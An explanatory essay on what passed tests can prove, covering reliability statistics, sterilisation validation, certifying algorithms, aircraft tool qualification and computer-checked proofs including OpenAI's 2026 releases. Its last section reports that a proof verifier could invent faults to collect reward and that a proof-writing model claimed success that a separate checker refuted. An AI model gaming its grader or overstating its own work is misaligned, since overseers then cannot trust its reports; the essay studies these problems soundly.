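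Both axioms concern what can happen, not how often it does. Weyuker argued for her axioms largely from intuition, and other researchers disputed the set. Parrish and Zweben (1991), in *Analysis and refinement of software test data adequacy properties*, found that several of the eleven properties in an expanded list depend on one another, and questioned the list for that reason. The examples of the square roots and the two-stage program remain possible whichever list of axioms is best.

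### Whether a hidden defect does any harm

A defect is harmless if it doesn't change the output for any possible input. Jahangirova and colleagues excluded such cases from their experiment with artificial faults, reasoning that a program whose output is always correct contains no fault to detect.

A passed test covers only the inputs that the tester tried. A tester who used only odd numbers may miss a defect that appears when a customer enters an even one. Weyuker discusses a text-formatting program intended only for secretaries writing letters and reports. The testers might reasonably want to skip features that secretaries don't need, but then a manager decides that the programmers should use it too. She observes that features nobody was expected to use tend to get used anyway. She prefers to test everything that the specification promises. If the testers have covered only certain uses,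 they can record this in the specification and warn users about the rest.

The builder's case is stronger when the test inputs come from actual use and that use is unlikely to change. A defect that rarely affects the output in tests will then rarely affect it in use. But a system usually gets far more use than testing. If a fault causes a failure once in 100,000 runs, 1,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it, and a million uses will produce about ten failures. That may be acceptable if each failure is a misprinted letter, but not if each is a jammed valve in an emergency cooling system.

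Engineers also design some systems to mask faults. A plant may have three temperature sensors and act on the middle reading, so that one bad sensor does no harm. If the true temperature is 300 degrees and the sensors read 300, 301 and 350, the plant acts on 301, and a test of the whole system passes. But the plant is no longer protected against a second failure. If another sensor later drifts to 352, the plant will act on 350. Staff have to compare the three readings to find the first bad sensor before that happens. The software that runs an AI model can mask faults in a similar way.

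## How much a run of passed tests can prove

Even if nothing masks a fault, a tester who has seen no failures still has to decide how much that proves. Suppose a system fails on a random use with probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean run becomes more surprising as *p* grows, so the tester can look for the value of *p* at which it would have only a 5% chance:

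(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a system passes all *n* independent tests, the upper bound on its failure probability at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*. Twenty passes give a bound of 14%, and 299 passes give 1%. The tester needs 2,995 passes for a bound of one in a thousand.

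The contractor in the earlier example could skip the inspection only if the flush missed fewer than about one defect in 2,000. Demonstrating that by trial would mean planting debris in about 6,000 pipe sections and seeing the flush reveal it every time. A contractor who hasn't run a comparable trial is relying on judgement for the miss rate, the most important number in the decision.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" in a bound on the failure rate means that if the rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the system is good, which also depends on how many of the systems tested are bad. Suppose nine in ten of the systems tested fail once in a thousand uses and the rest never fail. All the good systems will pass 2,995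 tests, but so will 5% of the bad ones, and 31% of the systems that pass will be bad.

For a system that runs continuously, testers count failure-free hours. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). That chance falls to about 5% when *T* is 3/λ, so showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ hours without a failure. For a bound of one failure in 10⁹ hours, this is 3 × 10⁹ hours, or about 340,000 years.

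### When the bound applies

The formula holds only if the tests are independent and representative of how the system will actually be used. The tester must also recognise every failure and leave the system unchanged.

Passed tests can prove much less when their results are correlated. Suppose a tester asks a language model 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and the model gets either all the wordings of a question right or all of them wrong. The 3,000 answers give only 100 independent results, so the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. Real test results are seldom so strongly correlated, but Salako and Muhammad (2025) note in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from independence can matter a good deal. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for correlation by letting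 the chance of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed.

Drawing tests from real use is hard because different users do different things. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. Rare inputs are also easy to leave out, and a trained model that misbehaves only on one of them can pass any number of tests that omit it.

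When a test does fail, the natural response is to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad describe an analysis from 1997 in which Littlewood and Wright showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. In one example, the assessor wanted a 99% chance that the software would handle its next 46 demands correctly. That took 4,602 demands without a failure. With one failure, the total rose to 9,229, and with two to 13,855. (The fix has probably helped, but it may also have introduced a new fault that is worse than the old one.)

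### Claims too demanding to test

Some systems have to be so reliable that nobody could run enough tests to prove it. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that should fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Waiting for one failure would take 10¹⁰ hours on average, or more than 1.1 million years. The cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies to be tested side by side, which would cut the wait to about 114,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years.

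Both pairs of researchers then examined ways round the problem. One was to extrapolate from the progress of debugging, since a program fails less often each time someone removes a fault. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from one program, whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. According to the curve, the program would reach the aircraft standard once its developers had removed 23 faults. But even if the curve stayed accurate that far, the developers would have to test for about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault.

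Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing and fixing improve reliability more slowly over time because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and removing them leaves the rare ones. In one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was about 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

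Separate teams can also write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

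Even a small dependence between the failures of different software versions can matter, and testing cannot rule it out. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. Anyone who concluded that the versions failed independently would then underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

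A developer can also cite its record as evidence. Suppose *n* earlier systems, built by the same method, all met their requirements, and nothing else is known about the method. Littlewood and Strigini then put the chance that the next system will meet its requirements at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system falls short by some unknown amount. This estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure that. Mathematical proof could provide stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

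Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged the basic message still valid after 20 years. They also corrected readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on what tests can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. With that many tests, most of the remaining doubt concerns the simulator and the program that checks the results.

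Testing can still support modest claims. If one failure in a thousand runs is tolerable, three thousand passed runs are enough, and a short program may complete them in a few minutes.

### Combining tests with other evidence

The bound uses only the test results. A builder usually knows more, such as how the system works and how similar systems have performed. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for how reliable the system might be, and revises it as the results come in.

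An assessor's prior belief matters a great deal when tests produce few or no failures. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts out knowing nothing and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give only even odds on another 1,000 failure-free hours. To give even odds on a million failure-free hours after the same test, the assessor would essentially have had to believe the system was that reliable beforehand.

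Zhao and colleagues object that a complete prior nearly always contains assumptions that nobody can justify. In their alternative, *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs.

They apply this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road tests, that a car has met its maker's goal of being 100 times safer than a human driver, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as one. In the worst case that fits this belief, there is a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver. The odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are then 9 to 1, and road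 tests have to raise them to 19 to 1.

Every mile without a death favours the safer possibility. If *p* is the human rate and *g* is the goal, *n* such miles multiply the odds by about e^(*n*(*p* − *g*)). The assessor therefore needs

9 × e^(*n*(*p* − *g*)) = 19, so *n* = ln(19/9) / (*p* − *g*) ≈ 69 million miles.

The RAND Corporation's published calculation, which uses no prior, gives 275 million miles. An assessor who was only 10% confident at the start would need 476 million miles.

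Strong prior evidence thus reduces the testing needed by a factor of four. That could save a car maker a lot of money, but the gap that Littlewood and Strigini described was several orders of magnitude wide, and they had expected combined evidence to narrow it without closing it. An assessor with only this prior belief also cannot conclude that the car is safer than the goal, however many miles it drives without a death.

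The conclusion then depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be sound. It could also come from using conventional methods to verify a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, reaching 90% from a track record alone takes eight successes out of eight. The goal is about one fatal event in nine billion miles, so it would be very hard to know whether the earlier cars had met it.

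The number of clean demands required can also change a lot with the details of the prior. The example in which 4,602 were enough uses a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely. Salako and Muhammad kept only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three broad ranges and assumed the worst within each range, which raised the requirement to 46,861.

Updating the system also reduces how much its past tests can prove. Suppose the car has driven its 69 million miles without a death and the maker then installs new software. An assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles. One who is 80% confident needs about 170 million, which is more than the original car needed with no history. The second assessor needs so many miles because the strong belief about meeting the goal applied to the old version, and for the new version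 the assessor has only the 80% belief that it is at least as good.

If no feasible amount of testing before release is enough, the maker can release the system gradually, which makes the early users and the people around them part of the test. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, which limits the early risk and uses evidence from safe operation to support stronger predictions later.

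### Testing for sterility

A manufacturer of sterile fluids faces the same arithmetic, and can test only a sample because opening a bottle to test it makes it unfit for sale. If 1% of a batch is contaminated and the manufacturer tests 20 bottles, the chance of finding a contaminated one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Raising the chance to 95% takes 299 bottles. To show that fewer than one bottle in a million is contaminated, the manufacturer would have to open about 3 million.

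In March 1972 Sir Keith Joseph, the minister responsible for health, told the House of Commons that five patients at Devonport Hospital in Plymouth had died after receiving dextrose solution through a drip. All the solution came from a single sub-batch made by Evans Medical (Hansard, 1972). Two days later the Lords heard that inspectors at the company's factory had found a fault in the sterilisation process that could have contaminated the solution and might also have affected other batches (Hansard, 1972). *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution*, by Meers, Calder and colleagues, attributes the incident to faulty sterilisation of part of a batch and reports that at least four of the patients died of acute endotoxic shock, a reaction to toxins from bacteria.

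David Owen, a doctor and member of Parliament, told the Commons that 666 bottles of the sub-batch had left the factory in May 1971. Investigators had traced only 155 of them and found that a third of those were contaminated. Joseph replied that patients had probably received the untraced bottles without ill effects.

If a third of the whole sub-batch was contaminated, a random sample of 20 bottles would have missed the problem only about once in 3,300 times, so small sample size is a poor explanation for a failure on this scale. But that calculation holds only if the sample is random. When a fault affects only part of a load, bottles taken from the sound part will all pass, whether the sample is 20 or 200.

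The official inquiry, led by the lawyer C. M. Clothier, published its findings that July in the *Report of the Committee appointed to inquire into the circumstances* (1972). Hansard records its main conclusion as Joseph read it to the Commons. The committee blamed "human failings at Evans Medical, ranging from simple carelessness to poor management" of staff and equipment. It thought too many people believed that sterilisation was easy and that unskilled men could do it on simple equipment with hardly any supervision.

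Joseph passed the committee's technical recommendations to the Medicines Commission, including those on sterility testing and the maintenance of sterilisers. *An in-production method for testing the sterility of infusion fluids* describes trials of a sterility test with 12 organisms, some from the contaminated Plymouth bottles. A more sensitive test is more likely to detect contamination in the bottles tested, but patients receive bottles that have not been opened for testing.

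### Validating the process instead

Sterilisation is a special process, and nuclear rules treat welding as one too. Clause 8.5.1 of ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, requires a firm to validate such a process, and revalidate it periodically, if later monitoring or measurement cannot verify the output. *Process validation* means showing in advance that the process reliably gives the required result, and then controlling its conditions in every run.

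Clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485, the corresponding standard for medical devices, is broader. It requires a manufacturer to validate a process if later checks cannot or do not verify the output, so that faults would appear only in use. A manufacturer that could test its product but chooses not to must therefore still validate the process. This requirement became part of US device regulation in February 2026, when a revised rule that incorporates ISO 13485 took effect.

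For medicines, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Process Validation: General Principles and Practices* (2011) divides validation into three stages. The manufacturer designs the process, shows that it works in the plant at commercial scale, and then keeps checking during routine production that it stays under control.

Most sterile fluids go through an autoclave, a pressure vessel that heats its load with steam. An example protocol from DCVMN (2015), a network of vaccine manufacturers in developing countries, sets a cycle of 15 minutes at 121.1 °C. The manufacturer has to show that the cycle works with the smallest standard load, six trays of 340 vials, and with the largest, nine trays. This includes measuring how heat spreads through the load.

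A pocket of air can keep steam away from part of the load. Kirk (2025) explains that the machine must remove enough air from every surface, inside and out, for the whole load to be moist and at the sterilising temperature. The tests in NHS National Services Scotland's *SHTM 01-01 Part C* (2018) therefore include one for air leaks and another for the device that detects air.

Once a manufacturer has validated a sterilization cycle, the record of temperature, time and pressure confirms that each load went through it, according to training slides from DCVMN. Where regulators permit, the manufacturer can release the load on such records without testing the finished product for sterility, a practice known as parametric release.

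Heating records can support a much stronger claim of sterility than opening and testing any feasible number of bottles, because heat kills bacteria at a predictable rate. Suppose each minute at 121 °C kills 90% of the hardiest bacteria likely to be present. If a bottle starts with 1,000 of them, the chance that any survive after 15 minutes is about 10⁻¹². Laboratories can measure the killing rate on large numbers of bacteria and extrapolate to that figure, which nobody could confirm by counting contaminated bottles.

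Software developers usually can't add a safety margin like the extra minute of heat. Littlewood and Strigini note that software failures come from particular, unobvious combinations of events, whereas many physical failures come from too much of some identifiable stress. An engineer can guard against such stress by making a part stronger than it needs to be.

The figure of 10⁻¹² also assumes that the bottle was heated for the full 15 minutes. If a thermometer is broken, air is trapped in the chamber or an operator ignores the chart, some bottles may get much less heat, and the calculation no longer applies to them. The risk to patients is then roughly the chance of such a failure, which in any organisation is far greater than one in a trillion. The Clothier Committee's complaints about carelessness and management concerned this kind of failure.

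### Deming's argument against relying on inspection

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised Japanese manufacturers from 1950, argued more generally for improving the process. His third principle for managers, as quoted in Futurium's *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, was to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". Inspection finds defects only after the firm has made them, so a firm that depends on it accepts that it will keep producing them and can influence only how many reach the customer.

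This applies to the flush at the end as much as to looking into the pipes, which the contractor wants to stop doing, because both are forms of inspection. Deming would advise keeping the dirt out. In the contractor's calculation, that lowers *p*, the probability of debris, and with it the value of looking for debris at any stage. His argument justifies dropping an inspection after the process has improved, but gives no reason to prefer a later test to an earlier one.

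The essay on Futurium, a discussion site run by the European Commission, applies the argument to AI. Its author counts evaluations, output filters and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving, as inspection. He wants developers to build stability into the model instead, and promotes his own product for doing so but gives no results for it. A reader, Remy Wehrung, replied that mature, high-stakes industries tend to combine safe design with monitoring during operation and oversight afterwards. This seems the better reading of the industrial record, since even a validated autoclave needs its temperature monitored.

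In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), Deming allowed exceptions, such as complicated integrated circuits, where faulty items were unavoidable and the maker had to sort them from the good ones. His remedy also requires the maker to know which conditions produce the defects. Manufacturers of sterile fluids know what heat does to bacteria. But a developer who cannot say which features of the training data cause a fault in a model has no obvious process to correct, and has to keep checking the model for the fault.

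## Checking an output instead of the tool or reasoning that produced it

A builder can sometimes check every output before anyone uses it. If the check never passes a wrong output, the builder can trust any output it accepts without inspecting the tool or reasoning that produced it. By contrast, a manufacturer that opens 20 bottles has to infer that the rest of the batch is like them, and a tester who tries 3,000 inputs has to infer how the program will treat all the others.

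Checking the output is the strongest case for replacing inspection with a later test, because it avoids most of the usual problems with later tests. A hidden fault in the producer does no harm if the output is still correct. The output tested is the one that goes into use, so the test cannot be unrepresentative of service. Nobody needs thousands of passes to establish the producer's failure rate, because a producer that is wrong half the time has half its work rejected. The method depends instead on whether the checker is sound and checks the right property.

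### Answers that come with evidence

Most programs return an answer and nothing to support it. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues argue in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010) that this is unsatisfactory for complex tasks. A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a *certificate*, extra output that lets a simple checker confirm that this particular answer is correct.

Suppose an organiser wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. (Mathematicians would draw a graph with a dot for each guest and a line for each quarrel, and ask whether the dots can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins dots of different colours.) If this is possible, the certificate is a seating plan, and the checker confirms that each pair on the list of quarrels sits at different tables.

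If the answer is no, the certificate is a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. For example, Ann has quarrelled with Bob, Bob with Cal, and Cal with Ann. Guests round the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which is impossible with an odd number. The checker confirms that the number of guests in the ring is odd and that each quarrel is on the organiser's list.

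The program needs only a small addition to find the ring. It seats one guest, puts everyone who has quarrelled with that guest at the other table, and continues in the same way, recording which guest caused each placing. If two people at the same table have quarrelled, the program traces both placings back until the trails meet. The two trails and the quarrel form a ring with an odd number of guests.

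The organiser only needs to see why this odd ring rules out a seating plan. They don't need to know how the program works, or even that such a ring exists whenever seating is impossible.

Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher came to favour certificates after an embarrassing bug in LEDA, their software library. In 1991 LEDA gained a program that decides whether a graph can be drawn without lines crossing. The method had a sound mathematical proof, and the program passed tests on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared impossible to draw without crossings, together with a drawing that had none. They needed some days to find the bug.

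LEDA's program for testing whether a graph can be drawn without crossings already supplied a layout when it answered yes. Its developers changed it so that when it answered no, it also pointed out a part of the graph that makes a crossing unavoidable. Their first version was much slower than the original on large graphs, and they took some time to develop an equally efficient one. The finished program has about 900 lines of code, and the checkers for its output have 130. For another LEDA program, the figures are 280 and 26. Checkers this short are easier to get right, and Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn describe work in which researchers formally proved some of LEDA's checkers correct.

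A rejection also shows which component failed, so the builder avoids much of the work of tracing a fault later. But it leaves the user without an answer, so a program that controls an aircraft in an emergency needs other evidence that it will work, however good its checker is. Accepting one answer also doesn't show that the next will be right.

The checker must also compare the output with the original input. If a program given 3, 1 and 2 to sort returns 1, 1 and 1, a checker that tests only the order would pass it, even though the output doesn't contain the same numbers.

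For some problems, nobody has found a convenient certificate. McConnell and colleagues knew of none for finding the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. They proved that, in theory, any deterministic program can supply certificates with little extra running time. But their construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct, and users want certificates mainly because they lack one.

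### A check that relies on chance

A checker that sometimes passes a wrong answer can still be useful if the probability of that error is known and small. In 1977 Freivalds described such a check for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* by the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications of single numbers. Suppose a program returns *C* as the product.

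The checker tosses a coin *n* times to make a column *r* of zeros and ones. It computes *Br*, multiplies the result by *A* to get *A*(*Br*), and computes *Cr*. If *C* is the correct product, *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. Each of the three multiplication steps takes at most *n*² multiplications of individual numbers, so a round takes at most 3*n*².

In this example the last entry of *C* should be 50.

```
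A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 51
```

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

Two of the four equally likely columns expose the error. To see why the chance of detection is always at least half, let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry *d*, say in row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is then *d* times *r*ⱼ, plus terms that do not involve *r*ⱼ. Whatever the other coin tosses were, changing *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this entry by *d*, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. A wrong *C* therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and *k* independent rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

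With *n* = 10,000, the ordinary multiplication takes 10¹² steps. Twenty rounds of checking take at most 6 × 10⁹ steps, 0.6% as many, and the chance that they miss a wrong product is at most about one in a million.

Twenty passed tests of an ordinary program leave room for a failure rate of up to 14%. Freivalds's check does so much better because the probability comes from the checker's own coin tosses. It holds for every possible error, so nobody has to assume that the tests resemble actual use. But the producer must not learn *r* before it commits itself to *C*. If it did, it could return a wrong matrix that happens to give the right *Cr*, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved well once they recognised the test. (The argument also assumes exact arithmetic. When a computer rounds its results, the checker has to tolerate small differences, and small errors can then slip through.)

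### Tools for building aircraft software

Aviation regulators apply the same principle to the tools that programmers use. DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion for tools. Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that the tool itself is dependable. A developer must do this for any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a process required by DO-178C, unless someone verifies the tool's output as the standard requires.

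The compiler is the most important example. It translates source code into instructions for the aircraft's computer, and a fault in it could corrupt any program it compiles. Developers verify the compiled program and usually do not qualify the compiler. Once this verification succeeds, DO-178C treats the compiler as acceptable for that program.

When a tool does need qualification, the amount of evidence depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the software's level. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, lists the resulting qualification levels, of which level 1 is the most demanding.

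| What the tool could do | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss an error, when its result is used to justify omitting or reducing other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work omitted | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The second and third rows can apply to the same tool. AdaCore, another supplier, gives the example of a program that checks source code against a coding standard. The third row applies if the developer relies on the program only for that purpose, and the second applies if the developer also claims credit for objectives the program didn't directly verify. At levels A and B, a checker therefore needs stronger supporting evidence if a developer uses its result to justify skipping a different check.

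DO-178C also allows a later test to replace an earlier one. Low-level tests check individual routines, while integration tests check them together or on the aircraft's own hardware. If an integration test already achieves the required coverage of the requirements and the code, the developer need not repeat it as a low-level test. At level A, code coverage includes showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

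This rule deals with the most common problem in the Closure Compiler experiment, where most of the faulty code never ran, but it helps less with masking. The standard is more cautious about replacing integration tests with low-level tests, because low-level tests exercise less of the software's overall function.

Developers often measure coverage on the source code, but a compiler may add instructions that correspond to nothing in it, such as a check that a program is not reading past the end of a list. Full coverage of the source code does not show that anyone has tested these additions. At level A, the developer must also identify the added code and verify that it is correct. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), a US regulatory circular, tells applicants to satisfy all the objectives for their software's level, so a level A developer must do this even if the compiler has a good record.

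Another way to check a compiler's output is *translation validation*, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed in 1998. After each compilation, a separate program tries to prove that the compiled code behaves as the source code specifies. If it succeeds, the proof covers every input, including those no tester would have tried. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so the validator will sometimes reject a correct translation, and the developer then has to investigate or compile the code differently. The validator also doesn't check the source code against the design, so if a programmer has written an addition where the design called for a subtraction, it will accept compiled code that performs the addition.

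### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof is a certificate for a theorem, but people are slow to check long proofs and sometimes miss errors. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, accepts a step only if fixed rules of logic allow it. If the kernel accepts a proof written by an AI model, the theorem follows even if the model guessed or tried hundreds of bad ideas first, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning.

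Reviewers still have to check that the proof is complete. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and continue with the rest. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's repository of Lean proofs for ten open problems, released in August 2026, contained no such gaps. An author can also assume a statement by declaring it an axiom, so reviewers have Lean list the axioms each theorem depends on.

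On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, by an unreleased model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The kernel would have rejected the faulty argument if anyone had translated it faithfully into Lean.

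MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland thought most of the collection would be correct or fixable but expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he was concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, which were the majority.

### What people still have to check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For instance, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this can write a familiar-looking formula that means something else. A statement can also be true only because it covers no cases. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is provable because there are no such primes. An expert therefore has to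 read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, but if the expert misses an error, the check does not establish the intended result.

When a written paper accompanies the Lean code, somebody also has to compare the two. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper with the Lean code. In Lemma 8.6, OpenAI's paper claims a stronger estimate than the one in the Lean code it cites. The team concluded that the code does not guarantee that the paper's proof is correct.

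This does not necessarily undermine the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. The Lean proof may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true. A mathematician who wants to understand the solution will probably read the paper, whose argument Lean has not checked.

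People also have to judge whether a result is new and important. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant and one formally verified.

Outsiders also need access to the output. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved a result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered it, so other mathematicians could not check the proof.

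### Grading the answer or the reasoning

Many mathematical questions have a short final answer, which a computer can compare with an answer key. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s gets the correct answer, 1/4, but crossing out both 3s in 13/36 gives 1/6, which is wrong. The bad method does no harm if someone needs only the value of 16/64, but a teacher who marks only that answer may wrongly conclude that the student understands fractions.

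AI developers face the teacher's problem because they reward models for good answers during training, hoping the models learn to reason well. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato and colleagues (2022), compared two ways of training a model on primary-school word problems. One rewarded correct final answers, and the other gave feedback on the steps as well. The two produced similar rates of wrong final answers, but sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or a learned grader that imitated it. The researchers' best methods reduced the share of wrong final answers from 16.8% in earlier work to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

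*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) tested step-by-step grading on harder competition problems. The researchers trained one grader on human labels for about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model, and another only on whether the final answer was correct. For each of 500 test problems, a model wrote 1,860 solutions and each grader picked the one it rated highest. The step grader's choice had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the answer grader's choice and 69.6% for the most common answer.

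The graders were trained on different data, but those trained on step labels also did better in smaller experiments with matched data. The score counted only final answers, so it does not measure how many of the chosen solutions contained a bad step.

Later models did very well on short-answer tests, but this did not mean their proofs were sound. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng et al., 2025) tested 29 models on inequality problems, using automated judges to check their steps as well as their answers. Even leading models of the time gave fully sound solutions to fewer than 10% of the problems, and one model's score fell by 65.5 percentage points when its steps were graded as well as its answers.

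Grading proofs by hand is slow. When OpenAI tested a model on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, three former medallists graded its proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on using human graders throughout training: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

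Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier model to grade proofs. Experts first scored a set of AI-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier then learned to find faults and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ is the verifier's.

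The researchers realised that this reward repeated the original problem. If a proof failed at step 5, the verifier could invent a fault in step 2, give the proof a 0 and collect the full reward. They therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults that the verifier reported were real and justified the score. With its rating included in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. (The meta-verifier also supplied those figures, so they may be flattering.)

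They used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, this model tended to claim success even where the separate verifier easily found flaws, so the researchers based about a quarter of its reward on an honest and accurate assessment of its own work. In the last two rounds of training, automated grading entirely replaced human labels for new proofs.

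Human experts marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. For these contests, it wrote many proofs of each problem and improved them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed 64 separate checks. For every problem it fully solved, it produced a proof that passed all 64.

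That would be very strong evidence if the checks were independent. Even if each check had only a 10% chance of catching a flaw, all 64 would miss it only about once in 850 times. But the same model wrote the proofs and checked them, so if it can't detect a certain kind of mistake, all 64 checks are likely to miss it. Freivalds can multiply his probabilities because fresh coin tosses make the rounds independent, but asking one model the same question again doesn't make its checks independent.

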